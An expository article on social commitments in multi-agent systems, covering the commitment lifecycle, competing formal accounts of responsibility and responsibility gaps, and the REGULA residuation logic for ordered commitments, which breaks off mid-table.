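# Responsibility, control, safety and accountability defined by commitments in multi-agent systems

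## Commitments between autonomous agents

A multi-agent system is a collection of software agents that act for different people or organisations and have to deal with one another to get anything done, such as the agents of buyers and sellers in an online market, or those of a clinic, a laboratory and an insurer. In research on such systems, a commitment is a relation in which one agent, the debtor, owes it to another, the creditor, that a certain result will come about if a certain condition holds. Since the 1990s, some computer scientists have used commitments to describe what agents owe each other and to define other notions, including responsibility, control over what other agents do, the safety of a promise, and accountability.

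### Agents that nobody can command

In much distributed software, one component controls the others. The textbook chapter *Agent Communication* (Chopra and Singh, 2011) gives the example of the protocol by which several databases complete a shared transaction. A controller checks whether each database is ready. If all of them reply that they are, it instructs them to go ahead, and otherwise to abort. An eBay auction has no such controller, because the seller, the bidders and the auctioneer each decide on their own actions. If the auctioneer controlled the bidders, it could make any of them bid any amount, and the process would not really be an auction.

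Autonomy in this sense does not depend on how clever an agent is. A program that bids up to a maximum its owner typed in is as autonomous as one that reads the owner's messages and works out what she might like to buy, because no other party can operate either of them. The same is true of an agent that runs on a large language model. Autonomous agents are also heterogeneous, meaning that different people built them in different ways, and an outsider cannot count on knowing how any of them works inside.

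If autonomous agents cannot be commanded, they can only be governed by rules that they are able to break. *Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, uses "regimentation" for arrangements that make a violation impossible. A bank can regiment its own records so that no account falls below zero, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, a marketplace cannot stop a seller from taking the money and keeping the goods, and can only give the seller reasons not to. Those reasons have to apply to the person or organisation that the agent represents, its principal, much as a business owner bears the consequences of a government filing that her accountant prepared.

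The parties need a public record of who owes what to whom that any of them can check without inspecting the others' software, and commitments are meant to provide it.

### Two meanings of commitment

In artificial intelligence, "commitment" first described a single agent's attachment to its own plans. Planning research in the 1970s favoured "least commitment", leaving as many options open for as long as possible. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque specified how far an agent is committed to its goals by stating the conditions under which it may drop them. In the strictest version, as Rao and Georgeff summarise it in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, the agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. These commitments involve no second party, so an agent that gives up too early may be irrational, but it has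 not let anyone down.

Munindar Singh's 1991 memo *Social and Psychological Commitments in Multiagent Systems* distinguished an agent's internal, or psychological, commitment from an external, or social, commitment, which one agent has towards another. Researchers who had begun to study groups of agents in the 1980s resisted the distinction because they hoped to build social commitment out of psychological commitment, using mutual belief. Two agents mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes that each believes it, and so on without end. Looking back on the dispute in his 2012 essay *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh credits Cristiano Castelfranchi, who brought ideas from social psychology into the field, with arguing that social relations do not reduce to states of mind.

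Several arguments of unequal strength moved the field. One is that if a commitment's existence depended on the debtor's beliefs, the creditor could rarely establish that it existed. Suppose a merchant tells a customer that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday, and it does not. Chopra and Singh ask whether it would console the customer to learn that the merchant had sincerely believed it would. She could not even find that out without auditing the merchant's databases.

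Another argument is that, in ordinary business, an agent can have a commitment without the matching goal. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to all 120 passengers, but it cannot have the goal of seating them all. It expects some not to turn up, and it compensates any it cannot seat. If the definition of a commitment required a matching goal, the airline would have no commitment to some ticket holders, and it would be impossible to say which ones.

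The technical objection to requiring mutual belief is probably the most damaging. On a network where messages can take any amount of time to arrive, exchanging messages cannot create a mutual belief that did not already exist. Each confirmation must itself be confirmed, so one level of belief is always missing. If commitments required mutual belief, agents on such a network could never commit to anything, yet merchants and customers routinely do.

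A social commitment is defined without reference to the agents' mental states, so the creditor cannot infer from it what the debtor will do. A debtor with no intention of performing is exactly as committed as an honest one. Singh grants that a commitment is more likely to succeed when the debtor also has the corresponding goal, but he wants to judge the commitment separately from the goal. In his example, a trustworthy friend promises him a lift to the airport and fails to appear because of an emergency. The friend has a good excuse, but one must first establish that he violated his commitment. Programmers need to work with both goals and commitments, and *Azorus*, a 2025 programming model from Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, lets an agent reason about its private goals alongside its public commitments.

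### One purchase, five states

The standard notation is C(x, y, r, u). Here x is the debtor, y the creditor, r the antecedent (the condition that brings the commitment into force) and u the consequent (the result that is owed). Chopra and Singh illustrate it with a bookseller, EBook, and a customer, Alice:

C(EBook, Alice, $12, BNW)

EBook commits to Alice that if she pays $12, it will send her the novel *Brave New World*. The commitment is conditional when EBook makes the offer. EBook does not have to send anything yet, but it has given something up, because Alice can now oblige it to send the novel by paying.

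When Alice pays, the commitment becomes detached. Its antecedent has been met and is replaced by "true", a condition that always holds, which gives C(EBook, Alice, true, BNW). EBook now owes Alice the book unconditionally, and it discharges the commitment by sending the book.

A commitment can also expire or be violated. Suppose the offer is good only until Friday, so that the antecedent is "Alice pays $12 by Friday". If Friday passes without a payment, the antecedent can no longer come true and the commitment expires. Nobody did anything wrong, since Alice just didn't take up the offer. Now suppose that she pays on Thursday and that EBook promised delivery by the end of the month. If the month ends with no book, the commitment is violated, because the antecedent has come true and the promised result has become impossible.

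The deadline matters in that last case because, without one, EBook could put off sending the book forever and sending it would never become impossible. Singh's working test for compliance also addresses this problem. An agent complies if no course of the interaction ends with that agent as the debtor of a detached commitment it has not fulfilled.

The scheme does not specify whether the payment or the book comes first. If EBook posts the novel before Alice pays, its commitment goes straight from conditional to discharged. This does not mean Alice owes $12, because a commitment binds only the party that makes it. She owes the money if she has made her own commitment, C(Alice, EBook, BNW, $12), which is how Chopra and Singh interpret accepting an offer.

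A commitment is also violated only if its antecedent holds and its consequent can no longer happen. Suppose a fire destroys EBook's last copies while its offer to Alice is still open. *Commitments with Regulations* (Marengo, Baldoni and colleagues, 2011) gives exact rules for how a commitment changes as events occur, and under those rules EBook has not violated anything yet. The commitment stays conditional, even though its consequent has become impossible. It expires without a violation if Alice never pays, but it is violated as soon as she does, so EBook should withdraw the offer before then.

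The condition of a commitment can come true in parts. In an example from *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008), a pharmacy commits to deliver medicine if the customer pays and shows a prescription. Once she has shown the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to deliver if she pays. For promises about future conduct, this inference needs an extra assumption, because in the paper's logic "pays and shows" means that both hold at the same moment. Singh also treats the conditional form as the basic one and an unconditional promise as the case where the condition is already true.

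### Changing who owes what

Agents can alter commitments as well as keep or break them. They make most of these changes by communication alone, just as an umpire sends off a player by declaring it, but EBook cannot usually discharge its commitment by announcing that it has. The table gives the five operations as Chopra and Singh define them. The last two examples come from the case study by Marengo and colleagues, which applies commitments to Robert's Rules of Order, a code for running meetings.

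| Operation | Who performs it | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment begins to hold | EBook offers Alice the novel for $12 |
| Cancel | Debtor | The commitment ceases to hold | EBook withdraws the $12 offer in order to charge more |
| Release | Creditor | The commitment ceases to hold | Alice rejects the offer |
| Assign | Creditor | The debtor owes the same thing to a new creditor | A member to whom the chair owes a turn to speak passes the turn to a colleague |
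| Delegate | Debtor | A new debtor owes the same thing to the creditor | A member who owes the chair a vote hands the vote to another member |

The effect of cancelling a commitment depends on when the debtor does it. In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013), a debtor that cancels a conditional commitment merely terminates it, while one that cancels a detached commitment violates it. EBook may therefore raise its price before Alice pays by cancelling the old offer and creating a new one at the higher price. It can still cancel after she pays, but the cancellation will be recorded as a violation.

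Singh holds that debtors must be able to cancel commitments at will, since the alternative is to prevent them by force, which a system of independent parties cannot do. Restraint comes instead from the organisational context, his term for the body within which the two parties deal, such as eBay. If a tsunami destroys a supplier's factory and the merchant cancels and refunds the customer, the marketplace may not penalise the merchant. But a merchant who cancels because someone else will pay more may lose the right to trade there. This is coherent, though it means that a commitment is about as reliable as the context in which it is made. Singh says that if the marketplace is badly designed, either its designers made a mistake or the customer did, by joining it and relying on an untrustworthy merchant.

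Delegation is less settled than its row in the table suggests. In the definition by Chopra and Singh, delegation creates a new commitment with the new debtor, but the definition does not specify what happens to the old one. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wrote of shifting the role of debtor to another agent, which seems to free the first. His lecture slides from twenty years later, *Service-Oriented Computing*, also replace the debtor but add that the original one "remains ultimately responsible". This difference matters greatly when a task is delegated several times. Release raises the question of who may grant it, since the 1999 list allowed the surrounding group to do so as well as the creditor.

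EBook's commitment to Alice took effect without any action from her. Castelfranchi would have required her to accept it first, because he worries that a debtor who can commit unilaterally could threaten the creditor by "committing" to harm them. Singh replies that the creditor can ignore such a commitment or release the debtor from it, and that requiring acceptance misrepresents ordinary offers. For example, he is bound as soon as he posts a letter offering a student a research assistantship, even if the student takes weeks to answer. Where acceptance does matter, the parties can include it in the antecedent, so that one agent commits to send goods if the other commits to pay on receipt.

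Singh seems to be right about offers. An unanswered offer already constrains the agent that made it, and a theory that requires acceptance would need another term for that constraint. His answer about threats is less satisfying. It implies that a victim is owed a beating, which is strange even if she can waive it, and he in effect accepts this. Neither view, however, lets one agent commit another. A debtor's commitments always arise from something the debtor itself communicated, and Singh counts this among the differences between commitments and obligations, which a designer or an authority can impose.

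### Promising an act and vouching for a fact

The commitments described so far are practical, meaning that the debtor commits to bringing about the consequent. In a dialectical commitment, the debtor asserts that something is true. If EBook describes its copy as a first edition, it makes a dialectical commitment about the copy, in addition to its practical commitment to send it.

The same words can commit an agent either to an action or to the truth of a claim. When a shop quotes a price, convention normally treats this as an offer to sell at that price. A broker's quote for a share only reports the price of the last trade, and no one can hold the broker to selling at it. Chopra and Singh (2021), in *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, mention a seller who represents that it owns the goods on sale, and a nurse who, by calling a Code Blue, vouches in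 some hospitals that a patient has gone into cardiac arrest.

A dialectical commitment can concern the past, and the debtor need not believe the claim, since people take up positions for the sake of argument. Only the truth of the claim matters. A practical commitment concerns work still to be done, so unlike a claim about settled facts, it raises the question of whether the debtor can get that work done. EBook presumably has the novel in stock, but many debtors don't already have what they need to meet their commitments.

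### The physician's promise

Marengo and colleagues describe a patient who signs up with a physician. The physician commits that if she later shows any sign of heart trouble, she will be referred at once to a laboratory for tests, and a specialist will evaluate the results. The physician is the debtor and the patient is the creditor. The antecedent is heart trouble after signing up, and the consequent is a test followed by an evaluation.

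The physician relies on the laboratory to run the test and the specialist to read the results. Both are fully autonomous. They have their own schedules and principals, and the physician cannot operate either of them. Neither has made a commitment to the patient, so if she falls ill and the laboratory never runs the test, the physician's commitment fails.

The physician need not have kept quiet. People often promise things that others will have to do; a builder who agrees to hand over a finished house rarely does the wiring himself. But some such promises are better than others, and the physician could have made his without ever speaking to a laboratory. What would make his promise reasonable?

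## Responsibility that rests on a commitment, and responsibility that does not

If the laboratory never runs the test, the patient will complain to her physician, because he made the promise. Whether he should have promised depends on how much control he has over the laboratory and the specialist, but the promise alone seems to make him answerable to her. Some researchers have generalised this into an account of who is responsible for what among autonomous agents.

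Responsibility can be forward-looking or backward-looking. From the day the patient signs up, the physician has a forward-looking responsibility to get her tested if she shows signs of heart trouble. He has this responsibility even if her heart stays healthy. Backward-looking responsibility is for something that has already happened. If the patient falls ill, goes without a test and dies, her family will want to know whose fault it was. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) takes the distinction from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Both kinds of responsibility often fall on the same person, but the fault here may lie with a laboratory that lost the sample, even though the physician had the job of arranging the test.

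### From autonomy to commitment

The argument that responsibility rests on commitments goes like this:

1. Nobody can legitimately expect an autonomous agent to do what it has not undertaken to do.
2. A commitment specifies who has undertaken what, towards whom and on what condition.
3. So the commitments that agents have made settle who is responsible for what.

Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*, adopt a version of the premise about undertaking, in which an agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted. They do so partly because only the agent can tell whether it is able to achieve a goal. Suppose an organisation assigns a goal to an agent that cannot achieve it. When the goal fails, it is hard to blame either of them, because the agent never said it could do the job and the organisation had no way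 of finding out.

Marengo and colleagues consider a rule that a physician's referral must come before a surgeon's procedure. If a surgeon operates on a patient whom nobody has referred, someone has gone wrong, but the rule alone does not settle whether the physician should have acted sooner or the surgeon should have waited. A commitment to the same requirement settles this because it has a debtor, who is responsible for meeting it. If the surgeon has committed to the hospital that a referral will precede the operation, the surgeon must make sure that it does, and chase the physician for the referral if necessary. If the physician has instead made that commitment to the patient, the physician is responsible for the order.

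A commitment is only as precise as the parties' shared understanding of it. *Responsibility for Societies of Agents* (Conte and Paolucci, 2004) gives the example of Mary, who agrees to send an urgent fax for her colleague John. By ordinary office standards, she has also agreed to check that every page went through and to try again if not. She has not agreed to call the recipient and ask whether the pages are legible, which John would have had to request separately. A commitment can also be shared. If Mary and Ron both tell John that they will take care of the fax, without settling which of them will do it, he can hold the pair responsible, and they must decide between themselves who bears the consequences if it is never sent.

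### Harms that nobody promised to prevent

Conte and Paolucci's own theory conflicts with the premise about undertaking. They hold that any agent able to deliberate has a primary responsibility that does not depend on having agreed to anything. An agent is responsible for a state of the world if it can prevent that state. The responsibility is social if the state is a social harm, meaning that it leaves some other agent less able to achieve its goals, whether or not that agent notices. The responsible agent need not have caused the harm. People on a train who watch an assault and do nothing share responsibility for it, and parents are responsible for damage their children do. A small child may cause harm without being responsible for it, because the child could not avoid it.

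Mary's responsibility to John is of another kind, which Conte and Paolucci call task-based responsibility. It arises from a role or a specific commitment, and it requires that the other party count on the agent. John believes that Mary is obliged to send the fax, expects her to do it, and stops looking for other ways to get it sent. If she forgets, he loses the effort he spent finding her, the alternatives he passed up, and whatever depended on the fax. Task-based responsibility is close to a social commitment, but it also includes the beliefs of the person relying on it. A customer who fully expects a shop to let her down is still its creditor under Singh's definition, but under Conte and Paolucci's she is not counting on it.

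Primary responsibility makes a difference when the person harmed is not the creditor of any commitment. Suppose the physician's laboratory does test the patient's blood, and finds lead that almost certainly comes from the pipes in her building. The laboratory has commitments to the physician and perhaps to an insurer, but none to the other tenants. It reports the result to the physician, as agreed, and warns nobody else. Over the next year, several of the neighbours' children fall ill. Because the laboratory kept all its commitments, it is not responsible under the commitment account, but under Conte and Paolucci's account it is responsible for a harm it could have reduced by telephoning the housing authority.

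A health authority could cover this case with a commitment by refusing to license any laboratory that does not commit to reporting public dangers. The authority would then be the creditor. This is a sensible way to design a system, but it helps only with dangers that somebody foresaw and only with agents that joined. The reason for demanding the commitment is also that laboratories ought to report public dangers anyway, so their responsibility does not rest on the commitment. Baldoni and colleagues allow for this kind of responsibility. They separate positive accountability, for doing what others expect of an agent, from negative accountability, for not impeding or harming others, and they develop only the positive half.

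Primary responsibility has the opposite weakness of applying to too many agents, since almost anyone can reduce some harm somewhere. Conte and Paolucci accept that shoppers who buy suspiciously cheap goods share responsibility for child labour, though no single shopper could end it. They say that extenuating factors lower an agent's degree of responsibility, but do not work out how to measure it. They also want an outside observer to be able to assess responsibility, yet their test includes whether the agent could foresee the harm. An observer may have no way to tell this about software that another company built and keeps private.

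The two kinds of responsibility can also conflict. John has agreed to take the dog out, but he notices suspicious men in front of the house, where his young sister would be left alone. He should stay in. Conte and Paolucci's rule is that agents are accountable for the worse of the harms they had to choose between, so John is probably not accountable if the dog soils the carpet. By the same rule, an officer who kills thousands because he has committed himself to an army is accountable for those deaths. Conte and Paolucci also say that a person can bear primary responsibility for having accepted a task. Nobody can drop a primary responsibility at will, although a creditor may release a debtor from a commitment.

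The premise about undertaking therefore seems true of tasks but not of harms. No one may assign a job to an independent agent without its agreement and then complain that the job is not done. But it does not follow that an agent that has made no promise may hurt people or stand by while they get hurt.

### The bank teller

An agent can also break a commitment and not seem responsible for the result. Baldoni and colleagues mention a bank teller who hands over money during a robbery. She is an autonomous person and her action directly causes the bank's loss, but nobody would hold her to account for it, because she has no "avoidance potential", a phrase from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. As Dastani and Yazdanpanah summarise their view, a person is responsible for an outcome only if three things are true: she is an autonomous agent who acts intentionally and can tell right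 from wrong, her action helped to cause the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

Suppose the teller has committed to the bank that cash will leave her drawer only for a valid withdrawal. When the robber gets the cash, she has violated that commitment. If the commitments in force determined who is responsible in the backward-looking sense, she would be responsible for the robbery.

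An exception for robberies in her contract would always leave out some other emergency. It works better to keep the violation separate from the excuse, as Singh does with the friend who missed the airport run. The commitment then identifies whom to ask for an explanation, and whether she is to blame depends on further facts. *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, by Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, likewise lists responsible, blameworthy, accountable and sanctionable agents separately. Baldoni and colleagues go further and make control a condition of accountability.

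With any of these repairs, the argument supports a weaker conclusion than it first seemed to. Commitments determine who has forward-looking responsibility for a task, more or less by definition. They raise the question of who has backward-looking responsibility but do not answer it, and the rival accounts try to answer it directly.

### Causes and strategies

Dastani and Yazdanpanah sort the formal work on backward-looking responsibility into two families. One is built on causation and goes back to Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004). Roughly, an event causes an outcome if both happened and the outcome would not have happened without the event. Several events can each be enough on their own, so responsibility also comes in degrees. An event is responsible to degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other events that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. For example,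 Billy and Sue each throw a stone at a bottle, and either stone would have smashed it. Sue's throw makes a difference only if we remove Billy's, so k is 1 and each throw is responsible to degree 1/2. If a vote passes by eleven to nil, five people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each vote is responsible to degree 1/6.

The other family of definitions bases responsibility on what agents were able to do. Under the definition by Nils Bulling and Mehdi Dastani (2013), a group is responsible for an outcome if the outcome happened, the group had some joint action that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did, and no smaller part of the group had such an action. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021), in *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, use the story of a desert traveller to show how hard it can be to get from a group's responsibility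 to its members'. One companion poisons the traveller's canteen, another then empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst. Under Bulling and Dastani's definition, the pair is the responsible group, because neither companion could have saved him alone when the other's act would still have killed him.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility among individuals by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each member adds to the group over every order in which the members could join. In the desert example, neither companion adds anything without the other, so they share responsibility equally. Mu and Najib also compute stable outcomes in which agents weigh the responsibility they would incur against the reward they expect.

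These accounts and the commitment account disagree about an accident described in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025). Naumov's uncle was approaching a junction when the light turned yellow. Being law-abiding, he braked, and the lorry behind him ran into his car and broke his neck, though he recovered. The lorry was so heavy and so close that it would have hit him whether or not its driver braked. If the uncle had driven on, there would have been no collision.

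The uncle is responsible on the strategic account because he had an action that guaranteed safety and the lorry driver had none. He is also responsible on the causal account, because there would have been no crash if he had not braked, whereas nothing the lorry driver did after the light changed made any difference. Jiang and Naumov accept this result, although most people would blame the lorry driver. They remark that the uncle, a nuclear physicist, must have known about the lorry's inertia.

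Suppose that the two vehicles were travelling in convoy, and that the lorry driver had committed to the uncle that if the car braked, the lorry would stop in time:

C(lorry driver, uncle, car brakes, lorry stops in time)

The commitment became detached when the uncle braked, and the lorry driver violated it by hitting him. The uncle broke no commitment, so on this account the lorry driver alone is responsible.

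The lorry driver may object that once the light changed he was as powerless as the bank teller. But he had earlier chosen to drive too close, whereas the teller did nothing to bring about the robbery. A defender of the causal or the strategic account can include that earlier choice in the case. The driver could then have prevented the crash by hanging back, but the uncle could still have prevented it by driving on, so on either account both are responsible.

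| Account | Test for each driver | If the distance is taken as given | If the lorry driver's choice of distance is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Would the crash have happened without what he did? | Uncle | Both |
| Strategic | Could he alone have made sure that there was no crash? | Uncle | Both |
| Commitment | Did he break a commitment? | Lorry driver | Lorry driver |

The causal and strategic accounts leave out what each driver was entitled to expect of the other. Dastani and Yazdanpanah acknowledge that existing formal models still need to incorporate norms, such as traffic law. More work has gone into modelling what agents know. In one of their examples, two self-driving cars head towards a pedestrian who is hidden from one of them by a building. Under later versions of the strategic account, an agent is not responsible if it did not know how to prevent the harm, so the car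 whose view is blocked is not responsible unless the other car has warned it. The commitment account does include what each party may expect, but only if somebody has made the commitment. Without the convoy agreement or a replacement for it, the account gives no answer.

### Gaps and diffusion

Companies that deploy AI agents have begun to run into these problems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an August 2026 framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, warns that the fault in a chain of actions can be hard to locate. It adds that some outcomes have no single point of failure, because the system as a whole can behave in ways that no agent does alone.

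A "responsibility gap" can mean that the agent at fault, such as a machine or a child, lacks the moral standing to take the blame. Conte and Paolucci would then assign responsibility to whoever is in charge of the agent, such as its designer or user. Here the term means that no single agent is responsible for an outcome, however capable the agents are. Diffusion is the reverse, where more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome and each can blame the others. For example, two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. Either factory could have saved the fish by stopping.

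In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove what it takes to rule out responsibility gaps, which are outcomes for which no agent is responsible. They count an agent as responsible if, at some point on the way to the outcome, it had a strategy to prevent that outcome no matter what the others did. In one of their examples, launching Minuteman missiles requires an order from the President and then two officers turning their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, since each could have prevented it. If the country is under attack and the President declines to retaliate, nobody is responsible for the failure to respond. The President could not have guaranteed a launch, because either officer might have refused to turn the key.

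Their theorem concerns procedures for making yes-or-no decisions in which everyone can see the earlier moves. Such a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every possible course of events passes through a point at which a single agent can force either answer. The condition holds, for example, when a dean may decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three. The committee members vote by secret ballot and none can force a result, so none is individually responsible. The dean is always responsible, because she could have decided the question either way.

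Diffusion is nearly as hard to avoid. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that if agents move one at a time and see all earlier moves, any procedure free of diffusion must be an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. But having a dictator does not rule out diffusion. In the paper's simplified model of American lawmaking, Congress is a dictator because it can block a bill or override a veto, yet if the President vetoes a bill and Congress does not override, both are responsible for its failure. A majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, but the theorem does not cover it because the voters act at the same time. When nobody holds a deciding vote, it avoids diffusion only because it leaves a responsibility gap.

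These theorems are less worrying than they sound, because they depend on a demanding idea of prevention. The principle behind that idea, that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise, is disputed. All these papers quote Harry Frankfurt's 1969 formulation of the principle, but he was arguing against it. Someone who gladly does what he would have been forced to do anyway seems responsible, although he had no alternative. Diffusion is not always a fault either. In discussing forward-looking responsibility, Yazdanpanah and colleagues recommend that at least two agents share a critical task in a software system, so that one can step in if the other fails.

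Responsibility also depends on the order in which agents act. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance contest that requires a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume, and they are disqualified because all three choose different colours. If they chose independently, nobody is responsible, because no one could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chose first, both men are responsible, because either could have matched her. If she chose last, only she could have guaranteed a match, so she alone is responsible.

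Checking a large system for such faults is hard. Jiang and Naumov prove that when each agent acts once in a fixed order, and a logical formula describes which combinations of actions are bad, testing for diffusion is Π₂-complete and testing for gaps is Π₃-complete. The subscript is the number of alternating "for every" and "there is" steps in the condition being tested. Ruling out gaps takes three, because it means showing that for every bad outcome there is an agent with an action that would have prevented it for every later move by the others. Surprisingly, testing for both faults together is only Π₂-complete. None of these tests has a fast general method unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

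Commitments can fill a responsibility gap without a dictator, but the designer has to choose between commitments that agents can be sure of keeping and commitments that cover the outcome people care about. In many American states, a condemned prisoner gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible on the strategic account, since neither could have saved him alone. Jiang and Naumov show that having them decide in turn does not help. If each had committed to support any petition that meets a published standard, and this one met it, then each violated a commitment about its own vote, but that commitment does not cover the execution. To cover that too, the governor would have to commit that no innocent prisoner will be executed, and the board could make that commitment impossible to keep.

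### Taking risks

The accounts described so far apply only once something has gone wrong. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) extends the strategic account to cover people who are blameworthy even though no harm occurred, such as drivers who speed through a school zone and hit nobody. In one of its examples, a medical adviser must choose a treatment for a patient who has a 60% chance of dying if untreated. Treatment A lowers the risk to 55%, B to 30% and C to 10%. Under the usual strategic definition, an adviser who chooses A is not responsible if the patient dies, because no treatment was certain to prevent the death.

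Gladyshev and colleagues define three alternative standards. An agent may be responsible for failing to bring a risk below a fixed threshold when it could have, for not making the risk as low as it could, or for raising the risk. The adviser is at fault for choosing A or B under the lowest-risk standard, but is never at fault under the standard of not raising the risk, since even A improves on no treatment. The lowest-risk standard is too strict for a self-driving car. If the risk of an accident is 0.001% at the current speed, 0.005% at a higher speed and zero in a parking lot, the car would be at fault just for continuing to drive. The standard of not raising the risk makes more sense here, because it faults the car only for speeding up.

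Their main result is a logic that can express all of these definitions, with a complete set of axioms and an efficient procedure for checking whether an agent in a given model meets a definition. They do not claim that any one definition is correct; which standard applies depends on the setting.

Commitments can help with that choice. A debtor who gambles recklessly and gets lucky has still discharged an ordinary commitment to an outcome, but the parties can make the level of risk part of the commitment. If the adviser has committed to recommend whichever treatment has the lowest death rate, it violates that commitment by settling on B, even if the patient recovers fully.

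## Commitments to do things in a given order

The order of events often matters as much as whether they happen. An insurer may promise to reimburse an operation only if the patient got approval beforehand. A physician who promises a test and an evaluation means that the specialist will look at the test results, so the test must come first. A commitment whose conditions are plain facts cannot express this order, because a fact is true regardless of what came before it.

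For example, suppose the chair of a meeting commits to give each member the floor if the member asks for it:

C(chair, member, ask, give)

Marengo and colleagues point out that the chair can discharge this commitment by giving a member the floor before she asks. Acting early was harmless when EBook posted a novel before Alice had paid. But a chair could call on every member in the first minute, before anyone has anything to say, and owe nobody a turn for the rest of the debate. Changing the consequent to "ask and give" does not help, because that conjunction is also true when the giving comes before the asking.

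Marengo and colleagues therefore designed REGULA, a language in which a commitment's antecedent and consequent are regulations, meaning requirements on which events occur and in what order.

### Events and runs

REGULA is based on an older logic that Singh (2003) developed in *Distributed Enactment of Multiagent Workflows* to coordinate web services with different owners.

An event in this logic happens at most once. If Alice pays twice, a transaction number or a timestamp makes the payments two different events. Every event e has a complement ē, another event that rules out e for good. If e is Alice's payment by Friday, ē could be the end of Friday without a payment. Until one of them occurs, e has not happened yet. This distinction between "not yet" and "never" is necessary to tell an open commitment from a violated one.

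A run is a sequence of events, or one possible history of the agents' dealings. Regulations combine events with three operators:

- r ∨ u (choice): the run satisfies r or u, or both.
- r ∧ u (conjunction): the run satisfies both, in any order.
- r · u (before): the run satisfies both, and r comes first. More exactly, it is possible to cut the run in two so that the first part satisfies r and the second satisfies u.

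The last two elements of the language are the constants ⊤, for a regulation that always holds, and 0, for one that never can. The formula r · u requires both r and u to happen, though other events may come between them. The weaker rule "if e and f both happen, e comes first" therefore needs a longer formula, ē ∨ f̄ ∨ e · f.

The chair's commitment can now include the order:

C(chair, member, ask, ask · give)

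The chair creates this commitment to every member by opening the debate. REGULA has rules under which a physical event, something an agent does publicly, counts as a social event, such as creating or assigning a commitment. For instance, a waiter who pushes a menu card across a diner's counter may thereby offer to sell a coffee for $5. Both events happen at the same moment, and the same agent must perform both. Regulations mention only physical events.

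### Working out what remains

An agent needs to know whether an event may happen now and what will remain to be done after it. Singh answers both questions by residuation. For a regulation r and an event e, the residual r/e is the most permissive regulation that guarantees r is satisfied if the agents satisfy it after e. If r/e is 0, e would break r.

Eight equations are enough to calculate residuals. In the last four, r is a single event or a sequence, and an expression that mentions ē also counts as mentioning e.

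| Equation | When it applies | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0/e = 0 | Always | The impossible stays impossible |
| ⊤/e = ⊤ | Always | What is satisfied stays satisfied |
| (r ∧ u)/e = r/e ∧ u/e | Always | Treat the two parts separately |
| (r ∨ u)/e = r/e ∨ u/e | Always | Treat the two options separately |
| (e · r)/e = r | r does not mention e | The first step is done and the rest remains |
| r/e = r | r does not mention e | An irrelevant event changes nothing |
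| (e′ · r)/e = 0 | r mentions e | A later step came too early, or can no longer happen |
| (ē · r)/e = 0 | Always | The first step can no longer happen |

A single event e is treated as e · ⊤, so e/e is ⊤ and ē/e is 0.

Take the rule that a physician's referral must precede a surgeon's operation. Let b be the referral and a the operation. The rule is ā ∨ b · a: either the surgeon never operates, or the referral comes first and the operation follows. If the physician refers the patient and the surgeon then operates, the rule shrinks to "satisfied":

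(ā ∨ b · a)/b = ā ∨ a

(ā ∨ a)/a = 0 ∨ ⊤ = ⊤

If the surgeon operates first, the rule becomes impossible to satisfy:

(ā ∨ b · a)/a = 0 ∨ 0 = 0

A referral written afterwards cannot undo this, since 0/b is still 0. Marengo and colleagues work through the same formula but give the remainder after the referral as only a, which would require the surgeon to operate on everyone who is referred. This seems to be a slip, because under their own equations ā is still possible too.

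Singh reports that the equations are sound and complete, so they derive every correct residual and no incorrect ones. Because the residual contains everything that matters about the past, an agent can discard the history and keep only the residual formula.

### How a commitment progresses

Marengo and colleagues apply residuation to the two halves of a commitment. Suppose C(x, y, r, u) is active and an event e occurs. Their progression theorem gives the new state:

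- If r/e = 0, the commitment has expired.
- If r/e = ⊤ and u/e = 0, the debtor has violated it.
- If u/e = ⊤, the debtor has discharged it.
- Otherwise it remains active, as C(x, y, r/e, u/e).

They call the theorem technically trivial because they defined the four states so that it would hold. It is still useful, since anyone who sees the events can work out which state a commitment is in by rewriting two short formulas.

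A chair who calls on a member too early no longer benefits. The antecedent is still "ask", but the consequent has become (ask · give)/give, which is 0. The commitment expires if the member never asks for the floor, and the chair violates it as soon as she asks. This is harsh on a chair who is willing to call on her again. To allow for a second turn, the designer would have to treat it as a separate event and make the commitment about the turn that answers her request.

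The physician's commitment is C(physician, patient, signup · trouble, test · evaluate). If everything goes well, it progresses like this:

| Event | Antecedent left | Consequent left | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | signup · trouble | test · evaluate | Conditional |
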